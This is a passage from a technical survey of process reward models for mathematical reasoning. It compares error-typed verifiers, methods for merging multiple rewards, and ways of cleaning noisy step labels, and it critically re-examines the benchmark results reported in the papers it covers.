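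Zhang and colleagues use "representational collapse" in a third way when they describe their training runs. They report that the policy trained with written feedback keeps a higher entropy than the one trained with TANGO, and conclude that written feedback prevents the collapse they attribute to scalar methods. Policy entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are as it writes. It can drop because the policy has stopped exploring too early or because it has become sure of the right step. In either case, entropy describes the model that writes the solutions, so it is no evidence about whether a PRM gives different errors the same score.

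Zhang and colleagues claim that different kinds of error become indistinguishable, and they cite the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues as support. That study didn't test the claim, because it never sorted errors by kind. The closest evidence it offers is its labeling rule, under which annotators marked a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. A false calculation and a true statement that had to be undone could therefore get the same label. The study doesn't show whether the trained PRM also gave them the same score.

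Uesato and colleagues first tried to collect more than a label. They asked annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step, but gave up because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some annotators put the result of a calculation before the calculation. Others pulled the solution back towards the reference answer when the model was on a different but valid path. The team also had no easy way to check whether two annotators agreed on a correction. They could easily check agreement on the position of the first error, and it was 92% after they removed the least reliable annotators.

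## The case for scoring different kinds of fault separately

A verifier can return several scores per step, so a developer who wants more detail than a single score doesn't have to switch to written feedback. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, argue that the usual step score combines too much, because it covers both whether a step contains an error and how much the step helps to reach the answer. A score of 0.4 may mean that the step is probably wrong, or that it is true but doesn't help to reach the answer.

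This complaint is narrower than the one about the scalar bottleneck, and easier to test. If it is right, a PRM that first classifies a step's fault should score the step more accurately than a PRM that scores it directly.

### Three labels and two passes

Pala and colleagues built a model called PathFinder-PRM, which gives each step three yes-or-no labels:

- Mathematics: the step has no slips in arithmetic or algebra, misapplied formulas or invalid implications.
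- Consistency: the step agrees with the question, the earlier steps and any constraints.
- Correctness: the step has no errors and also moves the solution forward.

The name of the third label is confusing, because a true but idle step fails it. In the egg problem, some possible steps would get these labels:

| Step | Mathematics | Consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 eggs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
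| 4 × 12 = 46 eggs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 eggs broke, so 48 − 6 = 42 are left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann bought 4 boxes of eggs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A PRM trained only on the last column has the same target for the last three rows.

Most of the training data comes from PRM800K. A step that the human labellers marked positive gets 1, 1, 1, and a neutral step gets 1, 1, 0. This keeps the distinction that Lightman and colleagues dropped when they counted neutral steps as positive. For negative steps, the human label shows only that something is wrong, so the error types come from a language model with 32 billion parameters, which assigned all three labels. The team discarded the cases where the model answered 1, 1, 1, but a step that humans marked as wrong can still end up as 1, 1, 0, with neither kind of error marked.

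The team added about 55,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels, taken from a weaker policy's solutions. The same language model also labelled these, and the team kept only those where its labels agreed with the Monte Carlo label. This brought the total to about 400,000.

PathFinder-PRM scores a step in two passes:

1. The model reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and fills in two blanks, one for mathematics and one for consistency. It fills them in at the same time so that neither answer influences the other.
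2. The model reads the same text again with those two answers in place, and fills in a third blank for correctness. The probability of "yes" in this blank is the step score.

The second pass receives the first two answers as a plain yes or no, so a mathematics check made with 51% confidence looks the same as one made with 99%. The search program then uses only the final probability. PathFinder-PRM therefore tests whether sorting faults by type improves the single score, but not whether a search could use the types themselves.

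### What the separate labels add

Pala and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions. One still makes two passes, but the first pass predicts only whether the step has any error. The other has no detection stage and learns from the correctness label alone.

| Version | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| Without separate error types | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
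| Without the detection stage | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions and its accuracy at recognising error-free ones. PRMBench tests PRMs on subtler errors, sorted by kind. In the search, a 7-billion-parameter policy proposes eight candidates for each next step, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

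The ProcessBench result is the best evidence for separating fault types. Both two-pass versions do the same amount of computation, and the version with separate types scores 1.5 to 3.6 points higher on all four parts of the benchmark. On PRMBench, the types add only 0.4 points. The detection stage matters more there, although the version without it is better at spotting redundant and circular steps.

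The benefit also depends on the training data. When the team trained on PRM800K alone, the detection stage added 0.3 points on ProcessBench and 0.6 on PRMBench, and lowered the score on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an ordinary PRM without error types, scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, though it was trained on more than three times as much data.

### Where the search gain comes from

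The search results look like the practical payoff, with a gain of almost three points over either reduced version. The results for each test set are less encouraging:

| Test set | Full model | Without error types | Without detection stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC23 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MATH | 78.8 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Olympiad Bench | 36.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| College MATH | 55.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
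| Minerva MATH | 36.7 | 37.5 | 36.0 |

AIME24 and AMC23 come from American mathematics competitions and have about 30 and 40 problems. The full model leads the version without error types by two problems on AIME24 and four on AMC23. These six problems account for nearly the whole gain because the average gives every test set equal weight. The differences on the other four sets cancel out, and the full model does worse on MATH and Minerva. It also does worse than the version without a detection stage on MATH and Olympiad Bench.

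We can also count problems instead of averaging percentages. If MATH has its usual 500 test problems and Minerva its usual 272, the full model solves about 708 of 1,242 problems, compared with 707 without error types and 712 without a detection stage. I would not conclude from this that error types help search at all.

The comparison with other PRMs has a different problem. Pala and colleagues took the other models' search results from an earlier paper, where no PRM scores above 43.5% on College MATH. Every version of PathFinder-PRM scores at least 53.5%, even those without a detection stage, so the test problems or the grading probably differed. Excluding College MATH puts Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ahead of PathFinder-PRM instead of behind it, with averages of 48.3% and 46.9%.

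### Other verifiers that separate faults

Before PathFinder-PRM, Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, trained six PRMs, each to detect one kind of fault: contradicting the question, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, stating a false fact, or making something up. They rank solutions by adding the logarithms of all six models' scores over all steps, which gives the same order as multiplying the scores.

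With a small base model, the six PRMs picked a right answer from 64 candidates for 94% of problems on GSM8K and 57% on MATH. A single PRM trained on the same data with right-or-wrong labels did so for 89% and 54%. However, this compares six models with one, and combining several models often helps regardless of their labels. When Li and colleagues trained one model to recognise all the types of fault, it did worse than the six.

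A verifier can also score the parts of a step separately. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) splits each step into a plan and its execution and scores each in turn.

In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the verifier writes out four checks on each step: whether it fits the earlier steps, whether later steps make sensible use of it, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still helps answer the question. The verifier then gives a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". With 4 billion parameters, GPRM scores 73.9 on PRMBench and 74.3 on ProcessBench, well above PathFinder-PRM, although it also starts from a newer base model.

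Removing the validity check from an earlier training stage of GPRM lowered its ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 62.9, and removing the check against the question lowered it to 64.7. These are large drops, but each check also adds reasoning before the verifier decides, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of sorting faults from the benefit of reasoning longer. Hiding the later steps caused an even larger drop, to 56.3.

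### Using fault types to build the data

Error types can also be useful before training starts. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use them to produce faulty solutions whose first error they know exactly. They start with a chain of logical deductions verified by a symbolic prover, a program that checks derivations. They then put an error into one step and recompute the later steps as if the false result were true. The faulty chain is "counterfactual" because it shows how the reasoning would have continued from the error. Finally, a language model turns both chains into ordinary English.

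Their taxonomy has eleven error types in two groups. Seven types misread the truth conditions of a rule or the current facts, for example by treating "one or the other, but not both" as if it allowed both. The other four concern the structure of the argument:

- using a rule backwards, as in concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when the rule says only that rain makes streets wet
- using a fact before establishing it
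- arguing in a circle
- repeating a step

A step with a structural error can still reach a true conclusion. For example, it is invalid to infer from a wet street alone that it rained, but it may in fact have rained. Monte Carlo labels would often miss such a step, since a true conclusion seldom makes the final answer wrong. Chi and Wang know the step is faulty because they inserted the error themselves.

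The PRM they train on this data still labels each step only "true" or "false", and they rate a solution by its lowest step score. Repeated steps count as false along with real errors, so the output again mixes usefulness with correctness, which Pala and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Choosing among eight solutions with this PRM raised average accuracy on seven tests of logical reasoning from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. PRMs trained on mathematical data reached 57.5% and 61.0%. It isn't clear that the Llama version beats majority voting. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for majority voting, but the scores they give for it on the individual tests average 60.9%. They also didn't vary the mix of error types, so the gains may come from having the exact location of each error. In about 36% of the training examples, the error is a misreading of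 "one or the other, but not both", which isn't a typical error in mathematics.

### Four penalties in one reward

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses fault types in training the policy. In the first stage, the policy trains on hard problems with the help of sub-questions. In the second, a judge model divides each solution into steps and labels each step as useful, mechanical (correct but routine), redundant, a reversion (it needlessly abandons correct reasoning) or an error.

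A solution with a wrong final answer gets a reward of 0. Otherwise,

reward = U × P × L

U = share of useful steps

P = (1 − 0.05 m) × (1 − 0.20 d) × (1 − 0.25 v) × (1 − 0.40 e)

L = 1 / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

Here m, d, v and e are the shares of mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps, and N is the number of steps. The factor L favours short solutions.

Take a solution of ten steps with the right answer: six useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one error. Then U is 0.6, P is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.931 and L is 0.455, so the reward is 0.254. The next table shows how the reward changes if the judge gives the faulty step a different label:

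| Label of the tenth step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error | 0.254 |
| Reversion | 0.258 |
| Redundant | 0.259 |
| Mechanical | 0.263 |
| Useful | 0.309 |

Every label except "useful" lowers U by the same amount, so the kind of fault makes little difference. GRPO can magnify small gaps in reward when the solutions in a group are otherwise alike, but the gap between 0.254 and 0.263 hardly matters if some of them have wrong answers and a reward of 0. The reward also applies to the whole solution, so the faulty step gets the same advantage as the useful ones.

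The second stage raised average accuracy on four test sets only slightly, from 65.9% to 66.4%, but it shortened the solutions by 16%. When the judge gave each solution one overall score instead of labelling the steps, accuracy fell to 64.0% and the solutions got longer. This supports judging step by step, but it doesn't show that four kinds of fault are better than one, because no version of the experiment merged them into a single "not useful" label. Removing P lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, a surprisingly large drop for a factor that is 0.93 in the example above.

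It is also unclear whether the judge can distinguish the four kinds of fault. Two experts marked about 1,250 steps as useful or not useful, without sorting the faults into kinds. A language model's labels matched theirs 88% of the time, close to the 90% agreement between the experts. Liu and colleagues use that model for evaluation but a different one to set the training reward.

### Merging the scores

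One objection to separate scores is that best-of-N keeps only one solution, so the developer has to combine them into a single ranking anyway. This is easy if one solution is at least as good as the others on every score. If one has an arithmetic slip and another skips an inference, the developer has to decide which is worse. Li and colleagues multiply the scores, SCOPE-RL uses fixed weights, and PathFinder-PRM learns a rule from its third label.

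Once the rule for merging the scores is fixed, a PRM with one output could in principle learn to predict the merged score directly and rank solutions the same way. Separate scores can still help in choosing a solution in two ways. They may make the PRM easier to train, as the ProcessBench results suggest, and they let the developer change the rule without retraining. Redundant steps, for example, waste computation during a search but do little harm in a finished solution, so a developer might penalise them in the search and ignore them in the final choice.

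In training, it also matters when the scores are combined. Suppose a group has four solutions, and each can earn one point for having no errors and one for having no redundant steps. GRPO normally adds each solution's points, then normalises the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises the two rewards separately within the group, then adds them.

| Solution | No errors | No redundancy | Advantage, merged first | Advantage, merged late |
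|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO also rescales the sums across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order. Merging the scores first makes A, B and C indistinguishable, and *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves the same for any solutions in a group with equal totals. Merging them late puts A ahead because A was the only solution to avoid errors, while two avoided redundancy.

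Late merging doesn't always preserve the difference. The GDPO paper describes three solutions, two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second. It says its method gives them nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly and every advantage is zero.

The GDPO experiments used rewards such as correctness and length, so they apply to fault types only by analogy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to keep its answers short scored 23.1% on AIME after training with ordinary GRPO and 29.4% with late merging. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so late merging mostly avoided a loss of accuracy while the answers became much shorter.

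*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other. It proposes splitting the policy instead. The table shows this implicit weighting. Nobody decided that avoiding errors was worth more than avoiding redundancy, but A ranked higher only because avoiding errors was rarer in that group.

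Explicit weights can also be hard to use. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length to a half, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by less than one percentage point. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. With late merging, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more answers ran over the limit. A developer could treat fault types similarly and count redundancy only in solutions without errors. SCOPE-RL applies such a condition to the final answer but not to the steps, where two redundant steps in ten receive the same penalty factor as one error.

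## The case that labels and training data are the weak point

Scoring each kind of fault separately doesn't correct errors in the labels. Some researchers therefore keep the single score per step, which they think would guide a policy well if it were accurate. They attribute PRMs' inaccuracy to noisy labels, unbalanced data and training targets that measure the wrong quantity.

### Two ways a Monte Carlo label goes wrong

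A Monte Carlo label depends on both the step and the skill of the model that continues the solution. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two resulting errors.

The first is over-estimation, in which a wrong step gets a high label because the model later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. One step factors the number as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A continuation that corrects this error reaches the right answer, 3 + 37 = 40, which raises the false step's label. In the paper, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100.

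The second is under-estimation, in which a correct step gets a low label because the model fails later. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the same PRM gave a score of 40.3 to a step that converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. The result is correct, but the printed working writes the last term as 1 and then adds 2, so the low score may be partly deserved. A clearer example is a correct first step on a problem so hard that all eight continuations fail.

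A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of that label is 1 − (1 − p)^8, or 57% when p is 10%. A correct step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time is therefore as likely to be labeled good as a wrong step from which it recovers 10% of the time.

A stronger labelling model doesn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with the human-marked errors in ProcessBench. On problems that a model seldom solved, its labels often placed the first error too early. On problems that a strong Qwen model usually solved, its labels often placed the first error too late, because the model could repair the error and still reach the right answer. Xie and colleagues tested seven labelling models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the models' hard labels agreed with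 human step labels only 61 to 67% of the time. By the earlier calculation for noisy labels, labels that agree this rarely carry less than a tenth of a bit of information per step.

### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on Monte Carlo labels, the judgements of a 72-billion-parameter language model, or the human labels of PRM800K.

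| Labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | – | 66.2% |

The first two rows are the cleaner comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. The human labels are for a different set of solutions, all to MATH problems, but they gave the best F1 with the fewest examples.

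The averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. On GSM8K, Monte Carlo labels gave the highest F1 of the three, 74.0. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH they gave 19.8, compared with 36.1 for the judge's labels and 44.3 for human ones. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels recognised only 54% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95% for the one trained on the judge's labels. Under-estimation would produce this pattern, since sound steps on hard problems often get bad labels.

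The Qwen team then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right, but the two methods tend to fail for different reasons, since the judge may misjudge a step, while the Monte Carlo label may reflect what happened after it.

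The filter cut a larger set from 3 million examples to 1.5 million, which the team used to train the PRM that scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. This PRM's best-of-8 accuracy is 67.6%, which finally beats majority voting.

### Why best-of-N can flatter a PRM

In the table, best-of-8 accuracy ranks the three PRMs in the opposite order from F1. The gaps are at most one percentage point, and all three PRMs do worse than majority voting, so the reversal is weak evidence on its own. But there is a good reason to expect some mismatch between F1 and best-of-8 accuracy.

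Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a PRM can lower it by correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of them, one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM in 53.9%.

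Zhang and colleagues at Qwen also found that some PRMs behave much like outcome reward models. Four openly released PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is its lowest step score, such a PRM often ranks solutions by their answers.

A developer who only wants right answers can reasonably test a process reward model with best-of-N. But best-of-N results are much weaker evidence about whether the individual step scores are accurate, and the case for better labels depends on that accuracy.

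### Cleaning the labels

Xie and colleagues first address over-estimation. A language model checks whether each continuation that reached the right answer corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For example, if a step claims that 481 is prime and a continuation corrects this by factoring 481 as 13 × 37, that continuation no longer counts in the step's favour.

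The remaining errors are correct steps with bad labels. To fix these, the team trains a PRM on the corrected labels, then replaces a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. The team does this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

With 128,000 solutions, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after the second. Best-of-8 accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter policy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but majority voting reached 75.8% without a PRM. The policy got 72.7% by writing a single solution without random sampling, so choosing among eight solutions with the unrepaired PRM was less accurate than using no PRM.

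The second repair assumes that when the PRM and a label disagree strongly, the label is wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first repair, but in their check the repaired labels still differed from human labels on 31% of steps. The jump in F1 suggests that the PRM was often right where it overrode a label. A model can learn despite scattered label errors, but it will probably reproduce errors that follow a pattern.

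Ding and colleagues clean Monte Carlo labels without a judge. They discard problems that the labelling model rarely solves. For the steps just before the first apparent error, they replace the hard label with the model's success rate after the step divided by its success rate on the whole problem. If a strong model solves a problem 80% of the time and succeeds from a given step 60% of the time, the label is 0.75. A weak model with rates of 40% and 30% gives the same label.

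They report that F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1, but cleaning the labels probably accounts for only part of this. In a comparison by Jia and colleagues, 19.9 is the score of a Qwen mathematics model that judges steps without any PRM training. When Jia and colleagues trained a PRM from that model, it scored 29.1 with this cleaning method and 27.8 with plain Monte Carlo labels.

### Scores too generous to plausible steps

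Even accurate labels can produce a biased PRM. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the bias to the large majority of correct steps in PRM800K and to standard training, which fits each step's label separately. A PRM can do well on such data by approving most steps that look plausible.

Qwen's filtered PRM accepts 95% of correct steps on PRMBench, but also 69% of wrong ones. It was trained on Qwen's own data rather than PRM800K, so the imbalance in PRM800K can't be the direct cause.

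Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same unfinished solution. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_correct − r_wrong)

where r is the step score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the correct step scores well above the wrong one, whatever the two scores are.

PRM800K supplies about 26,000 pairs. PRISM brings the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solutions and treating them as wrong next steps. For example, in solving a quadratic equation, a correct final root is a bad next step if the algebra leading to it is missing. The added pairs teach the PRM to give a skipped inference a low score, as it would a false calculation. PRISM may therefore get better at catching both faults while giving them more similar scores.

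PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Standard training with added data reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from training on comparisons. However, PRISM discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from, even though these are the PRM's worst mistakes.

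#### Which error does more harm

Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra rejections because of a proof about best-of-N. Suppose a share p of the policy's solutions is right, and a reward model simply approves or rejects each solution. It approves a share a of the wrong solutions and rejects a share b of the right ones. With a very large number of samples, best-of-N picks one of the approved solutions, and the chance that it is right is

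p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

If the reward model never approves a wrong solution, every solution it approves is correct, and rejecting some correct solutions only means that the policy needs more samples. If the reward model approves half the wrong solutions and 30% of the policy's solutions are correct, the chance that an approved solution is correct can't exceed 46%, however many samples the policy draws.

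The proof treats the two errors separately, but PRMs make both. If the reward model in the second case also rejects a fifth of the right solutions, the limit drops from 46% to 41%, so these rejections do more than slow the search. The limit depends on the ratio a / (1 − b). If PRMBench's step error rates roughly match the error rates on whole solutions, PRISM lowers this ratio from 0.72 to 0.54, which would still raise the limit overall.

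In GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, replacing Qwen's PRM with PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH. Accuracy fell slightly on Minerva and OlympiadBench.

### Exact labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, get labels without sampling continuations or asking people. They use puzzles such as stacking blocks or taking lift passengers to their floors, for which a program can find the best plan. The program grades each action:

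| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current state | 0 |
| Possible, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| The best plan from here returns to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not part of any best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a best plan | 1 |

Templates turn the actions into English, which gives about a million labelled steps.

These scores nearly encode the kind of fault in a single number. But a score is ambiguous when the PRM is uncertain, because Pisano and Navigli train it by regression, so its ideal output is the average of the likely values. A score of 0.25 could mean a dead end, or an action that is equally likely to be impossible or to need backtracking.

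Adding the planning data to existing training data helped most where the existing labels were worst:

| PRM | F1 without planning data | F1 with planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, Math-Shepherd labels | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama base, PRM800K labels | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen base, PRM800K labels | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen's filtered PRM | 73.5 | 73.6 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average relative improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, most of which comes from the first row. In five subjects outside mathematics, including medicine and physics, the filtered PRM improved more, from 28.2 to 31.8.

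### Learning step scores from final answers

Jia and colleagues do without step labels altogether. Their PRM estimates, at each step, the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. A formula combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution, and training compares only that with whether the final answer was right:

Σ w_t × p_t, with w_t proportional to exp(p_t / α)

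The weights add up to 1 and are larger for steps that look worse, so the solution is scored as roughly as bad as its worst step. Suppose the estimates for three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, where higher is worse. With α = 0.2, the last step gets 96% of the weight and the total is 0.87. With α = 1, it gets 53% and the total is 0.52.

Using only the worst step would fit the idea more exactly, but in early trials the PRM then gave useful estimates only for the last step. The last step is enough to predict the outcome, so training did not push the model to learn about the others. Spreading the weight makes every step contribute to the prediction.

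With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next best method without human step labels. The gap was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that PRMs trained on human step labels remain better.

In a further experiment that helps explain why, the team trained a PRM on human-labelled solutions, using only whether each contained a faulty step, not where it was. This PRM performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. The exact position of the error mattered surprisingly little in this experiment, as long as the label for the whole solution was accurate. Labels based on final answers are less accurate, because some faulty solutions end in the right answer.

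### Outcome and process models outside mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs with outcome reward models in 14 subjects, including law and medicine. They trained two versions of each, one that gives a score directly and one that first writes an explanation.

In mathematics, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM overall. Across the 14 subjects, the direct PRM and direct ORM were about equal, the ORM with explanations was best, and the PRM with explanations was not competitive. Lee and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the length of the solutions and noise in the step labels.

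Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. Lee and colleagues' direct PRM rates a solution by its lowest step score, so one false alarm can give a sound solution a low rating. If a PRM judges each sound step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 82% chance of raising no false alarm over ten sound steps and a 45% chance over forty. Lee and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error need not grow. This growth would occur even with perfect training labels.

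The measurements only partly support this. Both PRMs got worse at recognising right answers as solutions got longer. But across subjects, the direct PRM's advantage over majority voting had almost no correlation with average length (−0.06), while the correlation for the PRM with explanations was −0.61.

To study label noise separately, Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random. This hurt the direct PRM badly, but it hurt the PRM with explanations less, so noise is less likely to explain the latter's failure in the 14 subjects. They attribute that failure to a filter that kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the step labels. Matching every label is harder in a long solution, so the filter mostly removed long ones, and the PRM was trained on shorter solutions than it was tested on. Filtering for agreement can therefore bias the training data even as it removes noise.

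Lee and colleagues also report that PRMs do badly on ProcessBench solutions that contain a faulty step but reach the right answer. Judging by their numbers, these are the same 521 solutions the Qwen team used. The Qwen team counts it as a failure when a PRM approves such a solution, while Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a PRM rejects one. A score can't satisfy both tests, so part of the apparent noise in PRMs is a disagreement about whether the score should measure correctness or value.

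### How far better labels close the gap

The repairs help most when the original labels are poor. They raised F1 from about 30 to between 44 and 57 for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but planning data added only 0.1 points to Qwen's filtered PRM. Even with better labels, the 72-billion-parameter version of that PRM scored 78.3 in the Qwen team's tests, below the 87.9 scored by o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024.

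The scalar bottleneck can't explain the gap either, because ProcessBench requires only the position of the first error, which step scores can express. A low F1 therefore means the PRM misjudged steps. The case for better labels is convincing here, but it leaves open whether a policy could correct its errors better if the feedback also included the type of error.

Testing that would require keeping label quality fixed while changing how much the score can express. Pisano and Navigli come closest to doing this. On PRM800K, they compared regression, which can place neutral steps between good and bad ones, with classification, which counts neutral steps as good. Regression raised F1 from 56.5 to 60.6 with a Qwen model and from 45.3 to 46.9 with a Llama model. On Math-Shepherd, which has only two labels, the two methods scored almost the same (30.4 against 30.6), so the gain on PRM800K probably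 came from the third label.

The larger gain is less certain because another team had trained the Qwen classifier. Part of the gain also looks like a change in strictness. On Omni-MATH, the regression model located more errors (50% instead of 30%) but recognised far fewer error-free solutions (57% instead of 86%). A third level on a single scale still doesn't distinguish an arithmetic slip from a skipped inference.

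Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared hard labels with soft ones, which record the share of continuations that succeed. The two performed equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Soft labels have more possible values, but the extra detail describes the chance of success rather than the nature of the error.

The PathFinder-PRM experiment that merged the error types is closer to the right test, but it didn't give the types to a policy. The Qwen team already had the material for such a test, since it instructed the judge to describe the nature and cause of each error and suggest a correction. But the PRM's training labels kept only the error's position.

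## Whether process reward models respond differently to different errors

In the equation example from *STRIDE*, an arithmetic error and a logical leap both score 0.2, but those scores are invented. To find out how real PRMs respond, researchers have to sort errors by type and compare the results. ProcessBench doesn't allow this comparison because its experts marked only where the first error occurs. Since 2025, several other benchmarks have also recorded the type of error.

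### Missed errors and shared scores

A PRM can give an error the same score as a correct step (a missed error) or give two different errors the same low score (a shared score).

Suppose a process reward model scores sound steps 0.9 and scores both an arithmetic slip and a skipped inference 0.2. Best-of-N selection still works, because a sound solution ranks above either faulty one. But correction is harder, because the scores show a policy only where its error is, not what kind it is. Selection suffers when the reward model misses an error. If the skipped inference also scored 0.9, best-of-N might pick the solution that contains it.

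When a process reward model misses an error, the error goes uncorrected, but a more detailed output format wouldn't help because a model that judges a step correct has no error to describe. Only cases where different detected errors get the same score are evidence that a single score per step loses useful information, and benchmarks mostly measure missed errors.

### How PRMBench plants errors and scores PRMs

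Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, test PRMs on 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, divided into nine categories. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to include a particular kind of fault. In one problem, a gelato cost 1,200 lire or $1.50, and the task is to find how many dollars 1,000,000 lire were worth. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125. The redundant version repeats this division in the next step, and the benchmark labels the repeated step as faulty.

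Eight of the nine categories contain planted errors. The ninth tests for false alarms, using only correct solutions that reach the same answer by different routes. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and found more than 92% of the rewrites reasonable. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty.

To compute the result, Song and colleagues apply each PRM's threshold, so that every step counts as either accepted or flagged. They then calculate two F1 scores:

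PRMScore = ½ × F1 on faulty steps + ½ × F1 on correct steps

The F1 on faulty steps is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of faulty steps that the PRM flags) and precision (the share of flagged steps that are faulty). The F1 on correct steps is calculated the same way, using correct steps instead of faulty ones and accepted steps instead of flagged ones.

This average can be misleadingly high even if a PRM finds almost no errors. In the redundancy category, about 13.3 of every 15.3 steps are correct. A PRM that accepted every step would get an F1 of 93 on correct steps and 0 on faulty ones, for a PRMScore of 46.5. Song and colleagues put random guessing at 50 and report that some models do worse. But about one step in six is faulty across the whole benchmark, so a coin toss would score only about 43. The lowest-scoring PRM in their comparison, Math-Shepherd's, got 47.0.

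### One PRM, eight kinds of fault

The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the filtered PRM from the Qwen team. The last column shows how often GPT-4o caught the same faults when asked to judge each step.

| Planted fault | Qwen's PRMScore | Caught by Qwen's PRM | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 49.0 | 3.5% | 70.4% |
| Circular argument | 55.1 | 16.3% | 66.2% |
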